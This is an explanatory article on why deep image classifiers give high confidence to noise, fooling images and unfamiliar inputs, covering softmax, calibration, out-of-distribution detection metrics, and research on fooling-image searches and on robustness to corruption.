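# Why deep image classifiers are confident about noise and unfamiliar images, and whether a second check on context helps

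## How an image classifier produces a label and a confidence

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. The best-known set of examples, ImageNet, provides about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, such as sea lions and bagels. Along with each label, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, called its confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes the usual way software uses this number, which is to accept the label automatically when confidence is high and abstain when it is low.

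A classifier can be highly confident about a picture that shows nothing at all. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced an image that looks like television static to a person, but a network trained on ImageNet labelled it a lion with near certainty. They had searched for that image, so it does not show how the network would label ordinary static. A person who briefly mistook the static for a lion would look again, find no legs or grass, and drop the idea. A classifier might be given a similar check, a slower process that tests the proposed label against the rest of the evidence. Whether this would catch the classifier's mistakes depends partly on what the confidence number includes and what it leaves out.

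### From pixels to a probability

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. A series of layers, each doing arithmetic on the output of the one before, turns the grid into a much shorter list of numbers called features. ViT-B/16, a widely used network, produces 768 features. Training adjusts the layers until the features separate the categories well, and nobody decides in advance what each feature means.

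In the last step, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for each category. It multiplies each feature by a weight stored for that category, then adds up the products and a stored constant. With φ for the features, W for the weights and b for the constants, the logits are z = Wφ + b. A classifier with 1,000 categories computes 1,000 logits, and its label is the category with the largest one.

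Logits can be any size, positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities the network applies a function called softmax, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write for category k out of K as:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. For example, a picture might produce logits of 5, 2 and 1 in a classifier whose only classes are dog, cat and horse. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and they sum to 158.5. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.94 for dog, 0.05 for cat and 0.02 for horse (these add to 1.01 because of rounding). The logit for dog is 3 higher than the logit for cat, which makes the probability of dog about 20 times the probability of cat.

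Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the first category, dog, a confidence of 0.94, and so do logits of −5, −8 and −9. Softmax therefore discards any information in the absolute size of the logits about how well the picture might match *any* category.

Confidence approaches certainty quickly as the gaps between logits widen. Doubling the logits in the dog example to 10, 4 and 2 raises the confidence to 0.997. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute this to the exponential function, which grows so fast that small increases in the logits can change the probabilities a great deal. Real gaps tend to be wider than the one in the dog example. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median gap of 5.5 between the top two logits for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection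 of small pictures in 100 categories. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, the median confidence was 0.9996 and the median gap was 8.3, which makes the top label about 4,000 times as probable as the runner-up.

The confidence is a single number, so it also leaves out much of the information in the image's features. Shin and Kim point out that for any given image, the 768 features of ViT-B/16 can shift slightly in 767 independent directions without changing the confidence, to a first approximation. A second check could use this additional information, but experiments are needed to show whether it helps separate right labels from wrong ones.

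### No place for "none of these"

Softmax probabilities always sum to one over the listed categories. Given an image of a teapot, the dog, cat and horse classifier must still divide all of the probability among those three categories. Its least confident possible output is a third for each. With 1,000 categories, the highest probability can be as low as 0.001, though Hendrycks and Gimpel note that an even split is uncommon in practice. A probability of 0.94 for dog therefore compares dog only with cat and horse, not with everything else an image could show.

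This design makes sense if the images a classifier receives in use come from the same distribution as its training images. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If it held, the classifier would not need a way to reject images.

To handle unfamiliar images, a classifier could be given an extra category for "everything else", but it would have to learn that category from examples. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) argues that the number of such examples is potentially infinite, which makes retraining on them intractable. The common alternative is to leave the classifier as it is and add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores each image and uses a threshold to accept it or reject it as unfamiliar. An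 OOD image is one from a different source than the training images. The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence as its score.

### Which unusual images to refuse

A classifier should still label some unusual images. Blurring a photograph of a dog, for example, is a covariate shift, a change in how an image looks that leaves its correct label unchanged. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, holds that a good system should still call the blurred dog a dog. A person sorting photographs into dogs and cars would not set it aside as unknown, and a system that rejected it would throw away a usable answer.

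Semantic shift occurs when an image shows something outside the classifier's categories. No available label is correct, so the system should refuse to give one. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include sea lion but not fur seal, and bagel but not doughnut. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found that ImageNet classifiers often labelled Galápagos fur seals as sea lions and doughnuts as bagels. Most of the seal photographs were identifiable, since a network trained on a longer list that includes fur seals labelled 92% of them correctly and mistook only 6% for sea lions.

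Researchers call images with no correct label near-OOD when they are hard to tell from the training images and far-OOD when they are easy to tell from them. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of other objects, such as apples and bottles, as near, and numerals, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's categories are too varied to separate near from far by meaning, so they grouped its test sets by how hard the images were to detect. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a grouping by similarity of meaning that puts the iNaturalist images under near-OOD, while Zhang and colleagues put them under far-OOD. Near-OOD results from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

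Pure noise (random pixel values) has no correct label either, so the system should refuse it. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and its mean confidence was 91%. But a plain confidence threshold let through at most 2.2% of two kinds of synthetic noise on three later ImageNet classifiers that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested.

The static that the classifier labelled a lion is a fooling image, which is an image that people cannot recognise but a classifier labels with high confidence. The classifier should again refuse to give a label, but this is harder to achieve than with random noise because whoever made the image was looking specifically for something the classifier would label confidently and wrongly.

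An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to the pixels of a real photograph that is too slight for a person to notice but changes the classifier's label. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a change could make a classifier label a lion as a library. The photograph still clearly shows a lion, so "lion" is still the correct label.

How odd an image looks is a poor guide to whether a classifier should refuse to label it. A classifier should still label a heavily blurred photograph of a dog as a dog, but it should refuse to label a sharp, well-lit photograph of a fur seal if it has no category for fur seals.

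Real photographs can show more than one thing, which makes it even harder to decide which images are out-of-distribution (OOD). Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from the classifier's categories, even in the background. They inspected 400 random pictures from Places, a set of scene photographs that researchers had used as OOD images for ImageNet, and found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of them, excluding unclear cases. In one picture, a strong network correctly recognised a pole beside an empty desert road, but the evaluation counted this as a mistake.

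### Calibration

Confidence is easier to use when it matches the chance that the label is correct. A classifier whose confidence does this is called calibrated. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 out of 100 labels with confidence 0.8 should be correct. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions, to get the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier.

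Classifiers are often overconfident. The ten-category classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) had a mean confidence of 0.981 on 1,000 images but labelled 92.4% of them correctly. Training may partly explain this. The standard training penalty for an image is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct category. In the dog example, doubling the logits leaves the label unchanged but cuts the penalty from 0.066 to 0.003. Guo and colleagues, who did not claim to have shown cause and effect, observed that a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower the penalty by raising its confidence, and that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated.

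The pattern has become less uniform since 2017. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094; an older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an error of only 0.038. Temperature scaling, a simple correction that divides all the logits by one constant, reduced ConvNeXt's error to 0.016. On heavily corrupted images, however, the same correction made EVA's calibration worse. This failure matters because researchers long tested calibration methods mostly on in-distribution images, meaning images of the kind the classifier learned from, as *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes.

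Calibration is not a very useful goal for images from new categories. A classifier with 1,000 categories, none of them fur seals, has zero accuracy on a folder of fur seal images, but its confidence in its chosen label cannot go below 0.001. We can still test whether unfamiliar images receive lower confidence than familiar ones. A network can do well on this test even when its confidence values are far too high. For example, the digit classifier that averaged 91% confidence on noise gave a random real digit higher confidence than a random noise image about 90% of the time.

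### Scoring a detector

That last figure is the detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of in-distribution images the detector accepts against the share of OOD images it accepts, as its threshold changes. The area under the curve equals the probability that the detector ranks a random in-distribution image as more familiar than a random OOD image. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

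Suppose a detector uses confidence as its score, and someone tests it on 20 in-distribution images and 10 OOD images, with these invented results:

| Confidence | In-distribution images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 5 |

Pairing each of the 20 in-distribution images with each of the ten OOD images gives 200 pairs. Each of the 18 in-distribution images at 0.90 outranks nine of the OOD images, giving 162 correctly ordered pairs. The image at 0.60 adds seven and the one at 0.40 adds five, for a total of 174. The AUROC is therefore 174/200, or 0.87.

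A working system has to pick a threshold. FPR@95 is the percentage of OOD images that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, so a lower value is better. Here, accepting every image that scores 0.60 or above lets in 19 of the 20 in-distribution images and three of the ten OOD images, which gives an FPR@95 of 30%.

FPR stands for "false positive rate", and papers differ in which images they count as positives. Bitterwolf and colleagues and Li and colleagues use in-distribution images, as the calculation above does, while Zhang and colleagues use OOD images. AUROC is the same either way, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, but FPR@95 is not. When OOD images are the positives, the threshold must reject at least 95% of them, and the false positives are the in-distribution images it also rejects. The table has ten OOD images, so the threshold must reject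 all ten, including the one at 0.95. That threshold also rejects every in-distribution image, so the same detector now has an FPR@95 of 100%. From here on, FPR@95 means the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

Neither measure reflects how often unfamiliar images appear in practice. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images will reject about 50 of them for every unfamiliar image that arrives.

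## Why networks are confident about images of nothing

ImageNet classifiers rarely give a confident label to random static. But a computer search can find static, abstract patterns and nearly blank images that the classifiers label with near certainty. Nguyen and colleagues first showed this, and most later explanations start from their results.

### Breeding images that fool a network

Nguyen and colleagues tested two networks. AlexNet, from 2012, had learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories and mislabelled 42.6% of test photographs. LeNet, a much smaller network, had learned to read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and misread 0.94% of them.

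An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites was used to find images that these networks would label confidently. For each category, it stores the image with the highest confidence so far. It repeatedly picks a stored image, alters it at random and runs the result through the network. If the altered image gets a higher confidence for some category than the image stored there, it replaces that image. Nothing in this procedure rewards an image for looking like a real object. The algorithm needs only the network's output, not its weights.

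Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. A direct encoding is a list of pixel values, which start out random and change independently of each other, so the images look like static. An indirect encoding is a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. CPPNs combine functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so their pictures tend to be symmetrical or repetitive, and one change to the network can alter the whole picture. People had used CPPNs on a website called PicBreeder to breed pictures that resembled real objects, and AlexNet's top label often fitted the breeder's description. Nguyen and colleagues had therefore hoped their search would produce recognisable pictures too.

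With LeNet, both encodings produced images that looked nothing like digits, yet within 200 generations its median confidence in them was 99.99%. This might have been because LeNet was trained on only 60,000 images, so the search was repeated on AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million.

Noise images were less effective at fooling AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, their median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 21.59%, though 45 categories reached 99%. Patterns from CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on the ones it labelled correctly. A confidence threshold high enough to reject half of the patterns would therefore also reject more than half of the correctly labelled photographs.

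The patterns did worst in the categories for dogs and cats. One possible reason is that ImageNet has many breeds of dog, and softmax makes them compete, so a pattern that scores highly as a Japanese spaniel must score poorly as a Blenheim spaniel. Another is that AlexNet was trained on more pictures of dogs and cats than of most other things, and had learned them better. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

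### Telling features without the whole object

People could not recognise the patterns unprompted, but once they knew the category they could often see a connection. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons.

Many patterns repeated one element over and over. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, the confidence fell slightly in many images, which means the extra copies had raised it. A real remote control, for example, has a limited number of buttons. If AlexNet had learned the overall structure of objects, the repetition should have lowered its confidence. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features instead.

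If the patterns contain features that distinguish the categories, other networks should respond to them as well, and to some extent they did. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the patterns bred on one of them, where guessing would give 0.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a network with a different design, agreed on about 20%. But only 6.1% of the patterns got the same label from both copies of AlexNet with at least 99% confidence.

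This partial transfer suggests averaging the confidence of several networks as a defence. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. They ran the search against the average, and after 4,000 generations it had found patterns with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 categories. For the average to reach 90%, each network must be at least 70% confident, so these patterns fooled all three.

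They also tried retraining the networks with fooling images in a category of their own. For LeNet, they added 6,000 fooling images as an eleventh category, bred new ones against the retrained network, added some of those to the training set, and repeated the process. By the fifteenth network, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but the search still produced images that the network classified with a median confidence of 99.15%.

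Retraining worked much better on ImageNet than on MNIST. A new AlexNet, trained with 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st category, had a median confidence of 11.7% on newly bred patterns, down from 88.1%, and was just as accurate on ordinary photographs. It also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images in the fooling category, although it had never trained on pictures like them. It had apparently learned what CPPN images look like in general. That may be easier on ImageNet because CPPN images differ more obviously from photographs than from handwritten digits. Such retraining would not necessarily help against fooling images of another style.

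### A category's region is larger than its examples

Nguyen and colleagues offered a hypothesis for this, based on the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model, such as AlexNet or LeNet, learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. Training draws boundaries between the categories, and these boundaries divide the entire space of possible images, including the parts with no training examples.

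A classifier is like a map divided by a line halfway between two towns, with every point assigned to the town on its side. Even a point in the middle of the ocean is assigned to one of the towns. That point may be much further from the line than the town is, so a confidence measure based on distance from the line would rate it as a particularly clear case.

Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the region a network assigns to a category can be far larger than the area covered by real examples. A search that only raises the network's confidence can move deep into that region without coming near a real example. The resulting image needs the features that separate the category from others, such as a baseball's red stitching on white, but not the rest of the object.

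A generative model learns the joint probability p(x, y), which also gives p(x), the probability of the image itself. In principle, it could label a pattern "baseball" but also assign the image a very low probability, which would be a reason to distrust the label. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this idea because generative models could not yet handle images as complex as ImageNet's.

### Confidence can grow with distance

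The hypothesis that confident regions may extend far from the training data doesn't describe how confidence changes with distance. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

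The result covers networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, every layer just multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants. Several such steps in a row are equivalent to a single one, so the logits are

f(x) = Vx + a

where x is the list of pixel values, V is a table of weights with one row per category, and a is a list of constants. A function of this form is called affine. If the image changes enough to switch some units on or off, V and a change too. The network as a whole is therefore piecewise affine: it divides the space of inputs into regions and has a different affine formula in each. There are finitely many regions, because a finite number of units can be on or off in only so many combinations. Each region is also convex, which means that a straight line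 between two points in the region never leaves it.

Multiplying every value of any input x by a growing number α moves the input αx along a ray, a straight line that starts at the all-zero input and continues forever. The ray can pass from one region into another, but it can't return to a region it has left, because each region is convex and so contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

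In this final region, the logit for category k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the category's row of V. As α increases, the logit changes with a fixed slope, v_k · x, and the constant a_k matters less and less. The gaps between the logit with the largest slope and the others grow linearly with α, so the softmax confidence for that category tends to 1. The proof assumes that no two categories have identical rows in V, because their slopes would then always be equal. It also excludes a negligible set of directions in which two slopes happen to be equal.

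For example, suppose that a classifier with two categories takes a single number x as its input, that all of its training examples lie between −3 and 3, and that for positive x the gap between its logits is 0.5x. With two categories, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)):

| x | Gap between logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The classifier is only moderately confident at x = 2, where it has training examples, and almost certain at x = 20, where it has none. Temperature scaling would only move this overconfidence farther from the training examples. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers the confidence at x = 20 to 0.993, but the confidence still reaches 0.99995 at x = 40.

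Not every classifier behaves this way. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, which compute the logit for category k by adding up a contribution from each training example x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l c_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Here c_kl is a learned weight, ‖x − x_l‖ is the distance between the input and the training example, and γ controls how quickly the example's contribution fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every contribution is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the confidence falls to about 1/K, where K is the number of categories. If there are two categories and a single example creates a gap of 3 exp(−0.1d²) between their logits at distance d, the confidence is 0.88 at a distance of 2 and 0.50 at a distance of 10.

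An RBF network has this property because, unlike a ReLU network, it measures how close an input is to the examples. Hein and colleagues said that finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee was an important open problem. They doubted that adding a generative model would help, since other researchers had found that some generative models also give high confidence to unfamiliar images.

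### Pixels have a limited range

The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. If 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, a ray starting at the black image soon leaves the range of valid images. Hein and colleagues say that, because of this limit, the theorem does not directly apply to images.

One experiment tested images at the edge of the valid range of pixel values. It multiplied uniform random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The experiment then brought the images back into the valid range by setting every value above 1 to 1. All four networks were more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the resulting images. Multiplying by 8.1 pushes about 88% of the values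 above 1, so the typical CIFAR-10 result would be a mostly white picture with darker and coloured specks.

These are valid images that the network classifies with very high confidence, but the theorem does not explain that confidence. Once an image's pixel values have been cut off at 1, the image is no longer on the ray and may be far from the final region.

Networks can be fairly confident about noise that has not been scaled. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 82.5% on blurred noise, compared with 94.9% on real test images. When Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for the version that made the network most confident, the mean rose to 100% after rounding, and the same happened with the other three networks. Penalising confidence on noise images during training made such failures much rarer.

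A classifier's confidence about ordinary but unfamiliar images depends on the network and the data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) describes earlier experiments by Katie Kang and colleagues, in which networks with very high-dimensional inputs tended towards a constant prediction on unfamiliar data. This was the constant that would have given the lowest error on the training set. For a classifier with equally common categories, it would be an even split between them, the lowest confidence possible. That would fit the finding that later ImageNet classifiers are seldom confident about plain noise.

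### Normalisation limits the logits, but not enough

The theorem also does not cover many current networks, because they contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the values beforehand does not change the result, so the output values cannot grow without limit.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that the logits of such a network stay bounded, so its confidence cannot approach 100% in the way the theorem describes. Batch normalisation, an older operation that rescales values using averages from the training data, does not keep the logits bounded, because an input far from the training data can still produce enormous values.

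Ziomek and colleagues proved a related result for idealised networks that are infinitely wide and fully trained. Without layer normalisation, the output grows without limit for some training sets. With one layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network, the average output over random starting weights is bounded for every training set and every input. In small experiments with networks of ordinary width, outputs kept growing linearly outside the training range without layer normalisation, but levelled off with one such layer. Ziomek and colleagues note that a bounded prediction can still be wrong.

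Whether normalisation bounds a transformer's output depends on where it is applied. Transformers, now common for both text and images, are networks whose layers add their results to their inputs instead of replacing them. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) show in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* that a large value can therefore bypass any normalisation inside the layers. Standard transformers still have a bounded output because they apply a final normalisation just before computing the prediction. Naim et al. tested this on transformers that predict the values of polynomials. As the inputs grew, the predictions levelled off at fixed values, whatever the correct answer was.

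The theorem does not automatically extend to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a GELU network and found that its output grew on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows in a straight line on one side and fades to zero on the other.

Limiting the logits does little to prevent overconfidence if the limit is high. ViT-B/16, the transformer with 768 features, ends with a layer normalisation. If its learned scale and offset were left at their usual starting values, the feature vector would have a length of at most √768, or about 27.7. The gap between two logits depends on the features and on the difference between the two categories' weights. At the maximum feature length, a weight difference of length 0.36 in the same direction as the features gives a gap of about 10, which with two categories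 means a confidence of 0.99995. So even if the theorem does not apply to ViT-B/16, the limit still allows the network to be almost certain about an image of nothing.

### Fooling newer networks

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, tested this directly by repeating the searches of Nguyen and colleagues on AlexNet, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, with more attempts than the original searches had. ResNet-50 is a network from 2015 that, like AlexNet, applies small filters across the whole image.

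They then added a much simpler search of their own. It starts from a black image and repeatedly changes one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel, keeping each change only if it raises the confidence in the target category. The result is a black image with scattered coloured dots. The table shows the median confidence across ImageNet's 1,000 categories and the number of images each search tried per category.

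| Network | Patterns (2,000 tries) | Patterns (50,000) | Noise (8,000) | Noise (50,000) | Dots on black (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 99.15% | 25.89% | 99.91% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 81.82% | 28.67% | 79.51% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 92.41% | 95.08% | 99.49% | 99.61% |

With the original number of tries, the AlexNet results are close to those of Nguyen and colleagues. But with about six times as many tries, noise fools AlexNet as effectively as patterns do. The original figure of 21.59% was therefore low mostly because the search was short, not because AlexNet could resist noise.

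The newest of the three networks, ViT-B/16, was the easiest to fool with noise. It reached 95.08% in the shorter noise search, when the other two were below 30%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that confident regions are unusually common among noise images for this network, but they do not establish why. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with patterns and noise, but not with dots, which needed to change only 1.25% of the image. So a network's age is a poor guide to its resistance, and a network that resists one kind of fooling image may not resist another.

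Retraining also looked less promising than it had in the original ImageNet experiment. When Gupta and colleagues added 10,000 fooling images as an extra category, the median confidence for patterns barely fell on AlexNet (to 83.97%) and ViT-B/16 (to 75.42%), and it rose on ResNet-50. This is probably because they retrained only the last layer, which leaves the network's features unchanged, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new network. Retraining clearly worked only for ResNet-50 on noise, where the median dropped from 79.51% to 2.60%. Even so, the dot search reached 99.72% on a retrained ResNet-50 when it had three times as many tries.

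All of these figures come from deliberate searches for images of nothing that networks classify confidently. Such images exist and are easy to find, but the figures don't measure how often a camera would produce one by accident.

### Separating the causes

Classifiers show misplaced confidence partly because they must choose from a fixed list of labels, even when the image is blank. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because networks without a list of labels have a similar weakness.

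In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the dot search on two networks that output a list of features, called an embedding, instead of a label. OpenCLIP learned to match photographs with captions, and DINOv3 learned from images alone. The search started with a white image and tried to bring its embedding close to a target. For OpenCLIP, the target was the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". For DINOv3, it was the average embedding of 50 photographs from one category. The search changed fewer than 1% of the colour values on average. The final embedding was closer to the intended target than to any of the other 999 in 94.1% of cases for OpenCLIP and 85.8% for DINOv3.

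Picking the nearest of 1,000 targets still forces a choice, but the similarity score can be low for all of them. Yet for OpenCLIP, the dotted images scored higher on average (0.33) than real photographs of the category (0.27). The same number of dots in random places did no better than chance. The dots had little effect on any other network. DINOv3 matched images made for OpenCLIP to the right target only 0.6% of the time. Mild JPEG compression also spoiled many of these images. The patterns of Nguyen and colleagues transferred much better between networks, perhaps because they contained features, like red stitching, that many networks use.

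A second cause is extrapolation. Training does little to control how a network responds to images unlike its examples. The theorem of Hein and colleagues describes an extreme case, in which the logits grow without limit. That growth cannot explain the dotted images, because the search rescaled all embeddings to the same length before comparing them. Evidently, a network can be badly wrong about unfamiliar images even when its outputs are not unusually large.

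Fixing overconfidence far from the training data does not appear to help much with actual images. Rashid and colleagues gave a network an extra "unfamiliar" category and computed its logit from the squares of the features, so that it outgrows all the others far from the training data. On noise multiplied by 10,000, this reduced FPR@95 from 100% to 0% for a network trained on CIFAR-10. On six sets of images with normal pixel values, two of which were noise, the average FPR@95 was 6.0%, against 51.1% for a standard network. However, an ordinary extra category without the squares did just as well, at 5.7%. Both versions had trained on 300,000 miscellaneous images as examples of the unfamiliar, and the improvement seems to come from this training rather than from the guarantee about distant inputs.

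The third cause is that a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its own categories apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs. It does not need to learn what sets aeroplanes apart from animals, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes the two.

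They demonstrated the problem by training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and testing it on dogs. A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without any feature that distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the features of the dogs overlapped heavily with those of the cats. A detector that measured how far an image's features were from those of the training images had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

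This limitation is separate from the closed list of labels, because adding a "none of these" option would not help if the features do not show that anything is wrong. Li and colleagues also found signs of it in larger ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They trained a linear detector on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector would have, and it still could not cleanly separate the two on the harder sets of unfamiliar images. A second check that relies on the same features would have the same difficulty, so for some images it will need to work from the pixels or use a model that has learned different features.

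## How noise and corruption lower accuracy

A grainy photograph of a dog still has a correct label, unlike static or an abstract pattern. But noise, blur, snow and similar corruptions make classifiers mislabel many pictures that people can recognise. The best networks have become much better at labelling corrupted pictures since 2017, mostly because they were trained on far more images.

### How noise spreads through a network

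AlexNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), whose first layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights. Its response at any spot is the sum of the pixel values there, each multiplied by its weight, or Σ w_i x_i. If noise changes every pixel independently by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the response changes by a random amount with this standard deviation:

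σ √(Σ w_i²)

For example, consider two 3-by-3-pixel filters applied to an image whose brightness ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One averages its nine pixels, so every weight is 1/9. The other detects vertical edges, with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically shifts the average by 0.03 but the edge response by 0.24. A faint edge, where the brightness rises by 0.1, gives a response of 0.3. The edge filter therefore often responds to a noisy patch of clear sky about as strongly as to a faint edge.

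Later averaging does not remove all of this error. Noise raises the edge response as often as it lowers it, but a ReLU unit sets negative responses to zero, so the average response to clear sky is about 0.1 instead of zero. The next layer therefore receives a weak edge signal across the whole sky.

The error can grow from there, because each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's output, including its errors. If the error grew by 20% relative to the signal in each of ten layers, it would end up about six times as large. But a layer that averages over a wide area shrinks random errors. The label changes if the noise pushes the gap between the top two logits below zero. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, the logits are the affine function Vx + a that Hein and colleagues used, and noise changes the gap between categories j and k by a random amount with standard deviation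 σ‖v_j − v_k‖. Strong noise switches many units, which makes its effect harder to predict.

### People and networks on the same distorted pictures

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, tested eight people and three networks on pictures from eight easy categories, such as butterflies and elephants. They degraded the pictures with either random noise, which adds fine detail, or blur, which removes it. The people saw each picture for 100 milliseconds, which is too short for an eye movement. The networks, including ResNet-50, had been trained on ImageNet and then adapted to the eight categories using 200 clean pictures.

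People labelled 99.3% of clean pictures correctly, and the networks did about as well. People were far more accurate than the networks on distorted pictures. Dodge and Karam then retrained the networks on an equal mix of clean and distorted pictures. This brought them close to human accuracy at most levels of distortion, but people were still more accurate at the strongest levels.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet on twelve kinds of image distortion. They collected 82,880 answers from people, who chose among 16 categories. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern replaced it to limit slower feedback processing in the brain. People still beat the networks on every distortion except minor colour changes. Their lead was small for low contrast and larger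 for uniform noise (a random amount added to every pixel), blur and rotation. Even people's fast recognition was more robust, so their advantage probably did not come from a slow second look.

The networks also favoured certain categories when they made mistakes. As the noise grew, people spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, but ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture with strong uniform noise a bottle. Dodge and Karam also saw answers concentrate in a single category. If noise only changed the logits at random, the wrong labels should vary more. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier paper from Geirhos's group, offers a possible explanation: networks may process the noise as part of the object's surface, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the picture.

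Training on distorted pictures removed the gap, but only for the distortions in the training set. Geirhos and colleagues trained a version of ResNet-50 from scratch on each distortion, and each network beat people by a large margin on its own distortion. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise to a person. But a network trained on either one was close to chance on the other.

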